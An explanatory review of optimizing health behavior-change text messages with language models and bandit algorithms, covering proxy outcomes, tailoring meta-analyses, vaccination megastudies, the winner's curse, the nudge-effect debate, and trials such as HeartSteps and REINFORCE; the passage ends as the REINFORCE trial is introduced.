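# Optimizing health behavior change messages with language models

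## What it means to optimize a health message

Clinics, pharmacies, insurers and public health agencies send messages asking people to do things for their health, such as getting vaccinated, coming in for a screening test, walking more or collecting a prescription. Until recently a person wrote each message, so a service usually had only a handful of versions to choose from. A language model can write thousands of versions, tailor each one to its reader and, given the right data, learn which ones get people to act. Outcome-optimized messaging means choosing or writing messages, or training a model to write them, to raise a measured response, such as the share of people who get vaccinated or refill a prescription.

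Much of this work concerns medication adherence, the extent to which people take their medicines as prescribed, because so many medicines go untaken. Up to half of patients do not take their heart and circulation drugs as prescribed, according to *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, the published plan for a large American trial.

*Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (Ho, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 9,501 patients at three Colorado health systems who were at least seven days late refilling a drug for a heart or circulation condition or for diabetes. About 79% of them had high blood pressure. Patients got a plain refill reminder by text, a text with behavioral nudges, the nudges plus a chatbot that followed preprogrammed rules, or no text. A good running example is one of these patients, whose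 blood-pressure tablets ran out last week and who has just received a text.

### From the text to the patient's interest

For that buzz to do any good, the patient has to notice the text, believe something as a result, form an intention to refill, and then do it. The pharmacy's computer records a proxy for this behavior. The tablets may or may not then improve the patient's health, and the improvement may or may not be worth having for this patient. The process can fail at any of these steps.

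Attention is the easiest link to overestimate. About 94% of the trial's texts reached a phone, but *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the replies and found that 47% of the patients in the texting groups had ever answered one. Some of the patients who never replied surely read the texts, but nobody knows how many.

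Beliefs matter when a patient misses medicine for reasons other than forgetting. A reminder that a refill is due does not help someone who feels fine and thinks the tablets are unnecessary, or who blames them for dizziness. An older definition, which *Improving the Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy* credits to Horne, treats adherence as a judgment in which people weigh their need for a drug against their worries about its side effects. Patients can be asked about that judgment by text. In *Randomised Trial of Text Messaging on Adherence to Cardiovascular Preventive Treatment*, Wald, Bestwick and colleagues (2014) texted patients to ask whether they had taken their medicine and, if not, whether there was a reason.

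A message can also be optimized for intention, which is what people say they will do. Researchers distinguish intention from uptake, which is what people then do, because intention is much cheaper to measure and is often the only outcome a study has. One of the Nudge texts, which PcMED Project's *RCT Results* reproduces, invited patients to reply 1 to promise a refill within two days, or 2 to say they were still working on a plan. A patient can reply 1 in good faith and then find that the pharmacy has closed or the co-payment is too high.

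A coaching app called Bloom illustrates the gap between changing minds and changing behavior. Its designers compared versions with and without a language model coach. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that people with the coach used the app five times as much and came to think quite differently about exercise, but both groups moved about the same amount. In *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health*, Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues (2026) distinguish micro-engagement, meaning taps, log-ins and replies, from macro-engagement, meaning the real-world habit that the tool exists to support. They blame much of digital health's weak clinical record on developers who measure micro-engagement and assume macro-engagement will follow.

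A proxy is something people measure in place of the thing that matters. Ho and colleagues used the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days in the year on which the patient had the drug available, according to pharmacy fills. If fills supply 219 days of tablets out of 365, the figure is 60%. The figure can be too high because some patients collect tablets and don't take them, or too low because fills bought with a discount card at an outside pharmacy may not be recorded. The number of "DONE" replies would be a worse proxy. The trial's reminders ended when the pharmacy logged a refill or the patient texted back "DONE", so choosing messages by this count would favor the ones annoying enough that patients replied just to stop them.

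This trial did not show a link between refills and health. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths were the same in all four groups.

The last link, from behavior to better health, gets the least study. Suppose a woman stops her blood-pressure tablets because she faints when she stands up. The clinic's texts catch her attention and persuade her, so she refills the prescription and takes the tablets. Every earlier link has held and the pharmacy record shows a success, but she is worse off. The World Health Organization's definition of adherence allows for her case because it depends on whether behavior "corresponds with agreed recommendations from a health care provider" (quoted in *Improving the Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy*). If she never agreed to take the tablets, or has good reason to withdraw her agreement, stopping them is not a failure. *Persistence as a Robust Indicator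 of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance* describes a European taxonomy that divides adherence into starting a drug, keeping to the dosing schedule and stopping. A seven-day refill gap looks the same whether the patient is running late or has stopped on purpose. Researchers have to decide how to count people who stop on purpose, and *Persistence to extended adjuvant endocrine therapy following Breast Cancer Index (BCI) testing* counted women who quit the drug on a doctor's advice as having persisted.

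### What goes into a message

Most health messages draw on a few kinds of content. For the patient with the lapsed prescription they might look like this:

| Kind of content | What it supplies | A refill text of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A prompt at the right moment | Your blood-pressure tablets ran out last week. Reply REFILL to reorder. |
| Information | A fact the person may lack | High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so you can feel well while yours is high. |
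| Gain framing | The benefit of acting | Taking your tablets every day lowers your risk of a stroke. |
| Loss framing | The cost of not acting | Skipping your tablets raises your risk of a stroke. |
| Social comparison | What other people do | Most patients at this clinic refill on time. |
| Feedback | The person's own record | You had tablets for 22 of the last 30 days. |

The social comparison text shows how a message can be unintentionally false. Of the 11,633 patients whose refills Ho and colleagues monitored, 9,501 fell a week or more behind on at least one type of drug. Telling those patients that most people refill on time would have been false, and counting refills would not have revealed the error.

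Real texts mix these kinds, which makes it hard to know which part had an effect. Canguçu, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Use of text messages to promote medication adherence and reduce blood pressure*, tried to separate two of them by sending patients health information with and without reminders of when to take each dose. Behavioral scientists call the separable parts behavior change techniques. A technique is the smallest component of a program that could itself change what someone does, such as setting a goal, making a commitment, or keeping a log. Eiselt and colleagues compare these techniques to the active ingredients of a drug. The standard taxonomy, cited in the coaching app paper *Bloom* (2025), lists 93 of them.

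A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. The "reply 1 or 2" text is a nudge because it turns a vague duty into a small promise and leaves the patient free to ignore it. People disagree about where nudging becomes manipulation, meaning influence that deceives, pressures or gets around a person's judgment. Tailoring is fitting a message to facts about one person, such as their beliefs, barriers or past behavior. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a language model that knew a participant was busy with exams suggested jotting down short walks between study sessions.

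Older messaging systems used an algorithm to pick a technique and then sent a fixed template. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) points out that a language model can choose the technique and write the message in one step.

### Four ways to optimize what a model writes

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict which words come next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose, which developers then refine in a second stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main post-training tools. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, while reinforcement learning rewards it for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. A health service that wants better refill texts can use either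 tool, or it can leave the model as it is and work on its inputs and outputs.

Writing a better prompt takes the fewest resources. The service can tell the model, for example, to mention the patient's drug, keep the message under 160 characters, or ask about side effects. It can also put sample answers in the prompt, as Hegde, Vardhan and colleagues (2024) did with replies from coaches in *Infusing behavior science into large language models for activity coaching*. Prompting needs no training data, though finding out which prompt works still takes people's responses. The choice of prompt can matter a fair amount. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on political opinion with 76,977 British adults. Conversations with models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale,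 compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive.

A service can also have the model write many messages and test them, for example by sending each of twenty refill texts to a random group of patients and keeping the one that works best. This takes many patients. By the standard formula, telling a text that gets 62% of people to refill from one that gets 60% requires more than 9,000 patients per text, or nearly 190,000 for all twenty. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that sends more of whatever seems to be working for people in a given situation, uses patients more efficiently. Another approach replaces the live test with a prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to forecast changes of opinion, then had it choose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only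 0.6 for models that companies had already refined heavily. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) had models predict how 301 young smokers would rate messages about quitting. Given each person's profile and seven earlier ratings, the best models predicted the exact score on a five-point scale a little under half the time. That is much better than the roughly 30% they achieved without the earlier ratings, but still too inaccurate to be a reliable basis for choosing messages.

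Fine-tuning on examples requires messages that somebody considers good. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 3,268 exercise messages by 25 experts, each labeled with the reader's readiness to change. Of 632 people who compared the model's messages with expert-written messages suited to their own stage, 68% preferred the model's. The weakness of this method is that the model learns to imitate its examples whether or not they ever changed anyone's behavior. Choosing examples by their results does not guarantee a gain either. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations and got an improvement of 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

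Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward, a number it learns to increase, instead of examples. The model writes a message, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write messages like the ones that scored well. This requires many scores quickly, and prescription refills are a poor source because they arrive days or weeks late and depend on pay dates and pharmacy hours as well as on the text. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade a second model that played the listener. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) built a health coach with no patients in the training loop. A simulated client talks to the coach, the coach tries several replies at the same point, and an AI judge scores each reply from 1 to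 5 on empathy and on two skills of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The coach then trains on pairs in which one reply did at least as well on all three scores and better on at least one, while the client trains to make remarks that cause the coach to do worse.

Training directly optimizes only the link of the chain that supplies the reward, so improvement in the later links is not guaranteed. The optimized systems just described used ratings, stated opinions, preferences between two texts, or another model's evaluations as their signal, and none used recorded health behavior.

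### How to tell whether a message changed anything

Suppose a patient gets a text and refills her prescription two days later. The text may have prompted her, or she may have been going to the pharmacy anyway. No one can observe what she would have done without the text, so researchers compare patients who got it with patients who didn't. That comparison only works if the two groups were alike to begin with.

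In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which message, so the groups differ only by luck in age, illness, income, forgetfulness and every other trait, measured or not. With thousands of people, these differences mostly even out. In the Nudge trial, the average age was 60 in every group, and 79% or 80% of each group had high blood pressure. If refills later differ by more than chance would produce, the texts must be the cause.

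The same trial shows how a comparison can mislead without random assignment. Shore-Plavec and colleagues also compared patients who chose to answer the texts with patients who stayed silent. Those who replied had their drugs available on 71% of days, compared with 56% for the silent patients, and the gap was still 15 percentage points after adjustment for background differences. But patients who texted STOP to leave the study also did 9.6 points better than the silent ones, and opting out of texts is not a plausible way to improve adherence to blood pressure treatment. It is far more likely that people who deal with their messages also deal with their prescriptions. This is confounding, a misleading association that arises when something else affects both of the things being compared. The paper's title describes engagement as "improving" adherence, though Shore-Plavec and colleagues acknowledge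 that they cannot establish causality.

The effect shrinks to about 2 percentage points under random assignment. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and it is easy to confuse with a percentage change. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic one, but the difference was only 2.3 points. A health service needs to know the effect size, meaning how big a difference the message made. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

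For the plain reminder, the adjusted gain after a year was 2.2 points, or roughly eight extra days of tablets. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.3 to 4.2. Because Ho and colleagues were testing three kinds of text against usual care, they set a stricter threshold for statistical significance, and none of the three met it. They concluded that the texts did not improve adherence at 12 months, though the data are compatible with a small gain. The data do rule out anything like the 10-point gain used in the original sample-size calculation. The texts raised adherence by about 5 points over the first three months, when late patients refilled about five days sooner.

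Evidence on optimized messages has to show whether optimizing changes what people do more than a plain message would, and whether the change serves them. In the Nudge trial, patients had medication for 62.0% of days with a plain reminder, 62.3% with nudges, and 63.0% with nudges and a chatbot, a gain of at most one percentage point. Milzer (2024) reported in *New JAMA Study Shows Text Messages Can Be Ineffective* that the trial's researchers planned to look next at whether artificial intelligence could do better over the long run. Refill data alone cannot settle whether the change serves patients, because a woman who refills her prescription but faints counts as a success.

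## Randomized trials of tailored messages and nudges

Computer programs were tailoring health messages decades before language models. For example, a smoker would fill in a questionnaire, and a program would assemble a letter from stock paragraphs that matched the answers. Someone who smoked to cope with stress would get a paragraph about stress. Researchers have run enough trials of these systems to estimate how much tailoring adds to a message's effect, and that estimate is a sensible baseline for language models.

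### How much tailoring adds

*Does tailoring matter?* (2007), by Noar and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants in total. The average correlation between getting the tailored material and changing the behavior, with larger studies given more weight, was r = .074.

On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), a correlation of .074 is small. Its square is about 0.0055, so the tailored material accounts for roughly half of one percent of the variation in what people did. The effect looks larger when converted into numbers of people. If 30% of the comparison group goes for a screening test, an effect this size would raise that to about 35% or 36%, depending on the conversion formula, or one extra person screened for every 18 or so who get the tailored version. If only 5% would have acted anyway, the same correlation would add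 about one and a half percentage points.

Noar and colleagues found that the effect of tailored material depended on what it was compared with. If the comparison group gets nothing, the trial measures the effect of receiving any letter plus the effect of tailoring. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) separates the two. It pooled 18 trials in people who had a long-term condition or were at risk of one. Tailored messages beat no information by 0.29 standard deviations, but beat general health information by only 0.16. If daily step counts had a standard deviation of 3,000, a gain of 0.16 would be about 480 steps, or five minutes of walking. Noar and colleagues' r of .074 converts to about 0.15 on this scale, so the two reviews roughly agree.

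The 2023 review accepted trials with very light tailoring, such as using the person's name. Half of its 24 trials had a moderate to high risk of bias, and it found no strong evidence that any particular theory or tailoring strategy worked better than another. It therefore gives little guidance on what a language model should base its tailoring on.

*A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) pooled 88 programs on smoking, exercise, diet and mammography. The effects shrank after the programs ended. Programs that kept reassessing people and updating their messages did better over time than programs that assessed them once. If the patient with the lapsed blood-pressure prescription was forgetting doses in January but is stopping because of dizziness by June, a program that asked her only in January would still be sending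 her tips about pillboxes.

The advantage of reassessment is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for tailoring itself. Krebs and colleagues compared whole programs, and whether a program reassessed participants was not randomly assigned. Programs that reassess people also contact them more often, and the number of contacts was one of the factors associated with effect size in Noar and colleagues' review.

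### Megastudies of vaccination texts

A megastudy is a field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample, with a common, objectively measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). A meta-analysis, by contrast, compares messages that different teams tested on different people, often with different outcomes. Duckworth and Milkman recommend an outcome that the partner organization already records for everyone, such as a vaccination or a gym visit. Step counts are a poorer choice because participants have to synchronize a pedometer, and motivated people may do that more reliably.

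Three megastudies have tested vaccination texts. The first began in September 2020 at 90 primary care practices in the northeastern United States. Twenty-six behavioral scientists designed 19 text programs for patients with upcoming appointments. One shared a joke about the flu, another asked patients to dedicate their flu shot to a loved one, and another included a quiz. The control group got only the usual appointment reminders.

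*A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021) reports on the 47,306 patients enrolled by the end of December. The texts raised vaccination by an average of 5% in relative terms, or about 2 percentage points over the control group's 41.8% (IZ Summit Partners slides, 2023). The most effective program reminded patients twice that a flu shot was reserved for them, and 46.4% of its recipients got vaccinated. Texts that sounded like something a clinic would normally send did better than casual, surprising or interactive ones.

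*A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages* (Patel, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) reports the full season of the trial, which ran until March 2021 and included 74,811 patients. The average gain in the vaccination rate fell to 1.8 percentage points, and the largest was 3.1. Three of the top five texts said "reserved for you". When Patel and colleagues compared the 19 texts by their features, neither the "reserved" wording nor the ordinary clinic style still had a statistically significant advantage. They suggest this may be because few patients were still getting flu shots after New Year, when the control group's rate was 7.6%, compared with 44.6% before. In an analysis of individual patients, "reserved for you" still had an advantage, but it was only just statistically significant (P = .04).

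Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of 22 text reminder programs or to no message. Over three months, the reminders raised flu vaccination at Walmart by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and all 22 programs had higher vaccination rates than the control group. The Communication Initiative's summary of the paper gives the control group's rate as 29.4%. The most effective program added 2.9 points with two texts sent three days apart, which the summary quotes as "It's flu season & you can get a flu shot at Walmart" and "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart."

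The researchers suggested that this wording worked best because people value things more once they feel they own them. They thought "waiting for you" may also imply that the pharmacy recommends the shot or that getting it will be quick. Duckworth and Milkman add that in follow-up experiments the wording made people feel the offer was exclusive, which partly explained its effect. If no one has set a dose aside, the message raises an ethical problem.

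*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) was the third megastudy and much larger, with 3.66 million patients of the pharmacy chain CVS in November 2022. All had completed their first course of COVID vaccination. About 490,000 got no text, and the rest got two texts a week apart. Every version mentioned that a booster was "waiting for you", and one also offered a free round trip to the pharmacy with the ride company Lyft. The White House had backed a similar program in 2021, but nobody had evaluated it.

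Within 30 days, 5.09% of the patients who received no text got a booster at CVS. The texts raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average. A reminder that offered a free ride added 0.97 points, no more than the 1.01 points added by the same reminder without the offer. The most effective text added 1.20 points. It suggested a specific appointment, such as "Tuesday at 2:00 PM at 1 Main Street", that matched the time and place of the patient's last vaccination.

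That suggested appointment is a form of tailoring, and CVS could do it from its own records. It beat the basic reminder by 0.2 percentage points, or about one extra booster for every 500 people texted. That gain is still worthwhile for a chain with millions of customers and texts that cost almost nothing. But sending any reminder mattered far more than its wording. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* attributes only about 20% of the best message's benefit to rewording. The trial had no version without "waiting for you", so we can't tell from it how much that phrase contributes.

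| Trial | Patients | Vaccinated with no extra text | Average gain | Best text's gain | People texted per extra vaccination (average text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' appointments, Patel and colleagues | 74,811 | 29.7% | 1.8 points | 3.1 points | 56 |
| Walmart, Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues | 689,693 | 29.4% | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 50 |
| CVS, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues | 3,662,548 | 5.09% | 1.05 points | 1.20 points | 95 |

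The last column is 1 divided by the gain. A gain of 2 percentage points means that 2 in every 100 people texted, or 1 in 50, get vaccinated because of the text. The other 49 get a text that doesn't change what they do.

### Experts cannot pick the winner

In the Walmart study, neither experts nor lay people predicted that "waiting for you" would work best. In the CVS study, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues measured the size of forecasting errors. They showed the texts to 199 members of the public and 163 behavioral scientists with PhDs, told them the control group's vaccination rate, and asked them to predict each text's effect.

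Both the public and the scientists expected the offer of a free ride to work best. The public's median forecast was that 25% of people who received this offer would get a booster within 30 days, and the scientists' was 12%. The actual rate was 6%. The scientists overestimated the gain from every text by a factor of two to seven. They also ranked the texts poorly. The correlation between their forecasts and the results was 0.24. For the public it was −0.01, which is no better than chance.

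The eight texts had such similar effects that they were hard to rank, and the scientists' forecast of about 3 extra points from a reminder was in line with earlier trials, although vaccination rates in those trials were much higher to start with. Still, most health services choose messages by expert judgment, which doesn't have much evidence behind it. The same problem applies to a language model that picks messages by predicting how people will rate them, as the models in Han and colleagues' smoking study did, because ratings are opinions, and opinions did not identify the messages that worked.

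### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Since nobody can pick the winner in advance, the alternative is to test. The standard formula for the number of people each message needs is

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average response rate, d is the difference to detect, and 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. With one message at 30% and another at 32%, p is 0.31 and d is 0.02, so each group needs about 8,400 people. Halving the difference to one point quadruples the number, to about 33,000. Detecting the 0.2-point edge of CVS's suggested appointment would take around 230,000 people in each group. CVS had about 490,000.

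The trial in doctors' offices had about 3,740 patients per text. Patel and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of about 3.5 points between a text and the control group. That is reasonable for testing whether a text works at all, but the trial was too small to distinguish two good texts that differ by a point.

Picking the text with the highest result also tends to overstate its effect, because each result is a true effect plus some luck, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If all 19 texts in the doctors' offices had been equally good, with 3,740 patients each, chance would still have scattered their vaccination rates with a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. The highest of 19 such results would be, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations, or 1.4 points, above the mean. The actual winner beat the average text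 by 1.3 points, about the lead that chance alone would produce, and Patel and colleagues' test could not rule out that the texts were equally good (P = .18).

The Walmart result is harder to explain by chance. With about 30,000 patients per text, the best of 22 equally effective texts would beat the average by about half a percentage point through luck alone, and "waiting for you" beat it by 0.9 points.

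Duckworth and Milkman recommend correcting the winner's result with James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls every result toward the average, and pulls harder when the results differ by little more than chance would explain. It cut the best text's gain from 2.9 to 2.7 points at Walmart and from 1.20 to 1.18 at CVS. Applying the same formula to the doctors' office figures reduces the winner's gain from 3.1 points to roughly 2.2.

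This matters for language models because they make messages much easier to write but no easier to test. If a model wrote 1,000 equally good texts and a health service tested each on 3,740 patients, the top-scoring text would beat the average by about 2.4 percentage points through luck alone. The service would have texted 3.7 million people without finding a better message. A contextual bandit would reduce the waste, but the number of patients would still limit how many messages the service could test, even if the model wrote better ones.

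### The dispute over how well nudges work

These vaccination texts are nudges, and researchers have long disagreed about whether nudges work in general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, covering areas from food to finance, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which they described as small to medium. An effect that size would raise the share of people who do something from 30% to about 46%. None of the texts in the three megastudies had an effect nearly that large.

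The most likely explanation is publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. It distorts estimates most when studies are small. Suppose a text truly raises uptake from 30% to 32%, and a hundred teams each test it on 400 people, half of whom get the text. In groups that small, a gain must reach about nine points to be statistically significant, so most teams will find nothing significant. If only the teams with significant gains publish, the published studies will show an average gain of at least nine points.

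*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that combines several models of how publication bias distorts results, giving most weight to the models that predict the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. For health behaviors it fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Text messages mostly belong to two of the review's categories. The average effect fell from 0.25 to 0.00 for nudges that give people information, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for nudges that assist them, for example with reminders.

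That paper's title overstates its overall result, because the corrected data for all nudges combined fit "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well. The data favor no average effect by about nine to one for health behaviors and for assistance nudges, and by over thirty to one for information nudges. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differ between studies in almost every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They make an exception to their title's claim for defaults, where people get an option unless they opt out.

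## Trials in which an algorithm chooses the message

A message whose average effect is near zero may still help some people while it bores or annoys others. If so, a service that learned which messages work for whom could have a larger effect with the same messages. Several research teams have tried this by letting an algorithm choose each person's message and learn from what the person does next.

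### How a contextual bandit learns

Most of these algorithms are contextual bandits. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who has to keep paying to find out which machine pays best. For the patient whose blood-pressure tablets ran out, a bandit that sends one text a day would repeat four steps:

1. **Context.** The algorithm takes in what the service knows about her at that moment, such as her age, how many drugs she takes and whether she took yesterday's tablet.
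2. **Action.** It picks one message from a fixed set.
3. **Reward.** The service records a number, for example 1 if she takes her tablet that day and 0 if she doesn't.
4. **Update.** The algorithm revises its estimate of how well that message works for people in her situation, and uses the new estimate next time.

The second step is the hard one. Suppose message A has worked 12 times out of 20 and message B 9 times out of 20. A's lead could be due to chance, so sending only A from now on could mean never finding out that B is better. But continuing to split the texts evenly would mean sending many people the message that is probably worse. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe this as a trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that looks best so far).

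Thompson sampling, a common solution, sends each message with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Before sending any texts, the algorithm treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption called a flat prior. If message A then has 12 successes and 8 failures, its plausible success rates form a curve called Beta(13, 9), where each number is a count plus one. The average of this curve is 13/22, or 59%. Message B, with 9 successes and 11 failures, has the curve Beta(10, 12), with an average of 45%. The two curves overlap a good deal because 20 tries per message are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

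To choose a message, the algorithm draws one random number from each curve and sends the message with the higher draw. A wins about 82% of the time, so nearly one text in five is still B. If the next text is A and it works, A's share rises to about 86%. If it fails, the share drops to about 78%. With ten times as much data in the same proportions (120 successes in 200 for A and 90 in 200 for B), A would win more than 99% of the draws, and the algorithm would rarely send B.

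The problem is harder when the algorithm also considers context. The simplest approach is to keep a separate tally for each kind of patient, but eight yes-or-no facts already make 256 kinds, most with no data. Practical systems therefore use a formula that adds up the influence of each fact, and many pool data from all patients. Gazi and colleagues point out that pooling steadies the early choices but pulls them toward what suits the average person, which works against personalization.

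Bandit algorithms also treat each message as affecting only the response that immediately follows it. A frightening text that gets a patient to take today's tablet would therefore receive full reward, even if it also led the patient to block the clinic's number next week.

Much of the early optimism came from simulations. In *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, Piette, Farris and colleagues (2014) simulated 60 patients who missed doses because they doubted their illness was serious, worried about the drug, or forgot. After 180 simulated days, 78% of patients took their medicine if a bandit algorithm chose the texts, compared with 73% for texts tailored from an initial questionnaire, 67% for random texts and 66% for plain reminders. When the simulated patients began to ignore texts that came too often, the bandit's lead over the other methods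 grew to 13 or 14 points, because it could learn to send no text.

The size of that lead depends on Piette and colleagues' assumptions that a text has no effect unless it matches the patient's reason for missing doses, and that a matching text cuts the chance of a missed dose by about 70% on average. A patient with a 65% chance of taking her tablet would have about a 90% chance on a day with the right message. No large trial has found texts to be that effective. In the Nudge trial, a year of texts raised adherence by about 2 percentage points. If even the best-matched text has only a small effect, there is much less to gain from choosing it.

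### HeartSteps and randomizing every decision

Before an algorithm can learn when to send a message, researchers need to know whether messages have any effect at particular moments. A micro-randomized trial tests this by making a new random assignment every time the system could send a message, rather than assigning each person to a group once, as an ordinary trial does. Researchers can then compare the same person's behavior when a message was sent and when it wasn't.

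HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, is the best-known example. In its first trial, about 40 inactive adults in the American Midwest used the app for six weeks while wearing an activity tracker. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains that the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, up to five times a day, at times the user had picked. It sent nothing if the sensors showed that the person was already walking. Five decisions a day for 42 days gave each person up to 210 random assignments, which made it possible for such a small trial to detect an effect.

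On average, a suggestion added 35 steps over the next half hour to a baseline of about 253 (p = .06). The effect was 167 steps at the start of the study and then faded. Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* cites the fading as an example of habituation, where people stop responding to messages they have seen many times. Habituation is a problem for bandit algorithms because the success rates they learn keep going out of date.

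The next version of HeartSteps replaced the fixed odds with Thompson sampling. At each decision time, the algorithm estimated the probability that sending a suggestion would lead to more activity than sending nothing, and sent one with that probability. It also tracked how many suggestions the user had recently received, to account for people getting tired of them. In an early check on eight participants, *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reported that they took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, when they wore the tracker but got no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. This before-and-after comparison included nobody on fixed odds, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of getting any suggestions or of joining a study about walking.

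It is also hard to tell whether such an algorithm has personalized anything. For some users, its forecasts settled into a consistent pattern, such as always favoring a suggestion over sending nothing. That could be learning, but it could also be luck, since a few good afternoons after randomly timed suggestions would lead the algorithm to send more of them. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this by simulating each user's time in the study 500 times, with the same algorithm making the choices but with suggestions making no difference.

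In the real data, 18 of the 63 users with reliable estimates had forecasts that almost always favored the same choice. That total is weak evidence, because about a fifth of the simulated trials produced a more extreme count. But for 17 of the 18, the forecasts favored sending a suggestion, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many. The algorithm had apparently learned something real about those people, but only to send them suggestions nearly all the time, which doesn't require any context.

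Ghosh and colleagues found better evidence that context mattered when they looked at how regular people's step counts were. For 39 of 60 users, the algorithm predicted that suggestions would work differently depending on whether the person's steps at that time of day had been steady or erratic over the past week. That was far more users than chance produced in the simulations. The designers had also expected app use to matter, but the algorithm learned such a difference for fewer users than it did in simulations where app use had no influence. These analyses test what the algorithm learned, so they don't show whether people walked more than they would have with randomly timed suggestions.

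A bandit can benefit from context only if different people or moments call for different messages. In *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyzed a micro-randomized trial of texts to people in cardiac rehabilitation. Tailored texts raised activity in the early phase of the program, but the researchers found no features of the texts or participants that explained the effect. Texts about walking seemed to work better than texts about sitting less, and men and people under 65 seemed to respond more, but these differences were not consistent across devices or phases of the trial. If such differences are small or absent, an algorithm has little to learn beyond whether to text at all.

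The HeartSteps team is still gathering data for its next algorithm. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a three-month trial that randomizes whether cardiac rehabilitation patients receive a walking suggestion, twice a day and with a 50% chance each time. The researchers will use the results to set the algorithm's prior, so that it doesn't start with a flat one for every new patient.

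Choosing the reward that the algorithm learns from is a separate problem. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Its algorithm sends reminders when it predicts that the person will open the app within 30 minutes. Opening an app is quick to measure and happens often enough to learn from, but it is only an indirect sign of eating less salt. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), rewards in this field are often short-term proxies like this one. Rewards closer to the goal arrive less often. Gazi and colleagues describe an early plan for a fifth HeartSteps trial in which the reward is a person's commitment to being active, measured once a day. The algorithm would make several decisions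 for each signal it gets to learn from.

### REINFORCE and the missing comparison group

The most cited trial of a bandit algorithm for medication adherence is REINFORCE, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 60 patients in Massachusetts who took pills for type 2 diabetes but whose blood sugar was above target. All patients got pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 patients received a daily text that the algorithm chose, and the other 31 did not.

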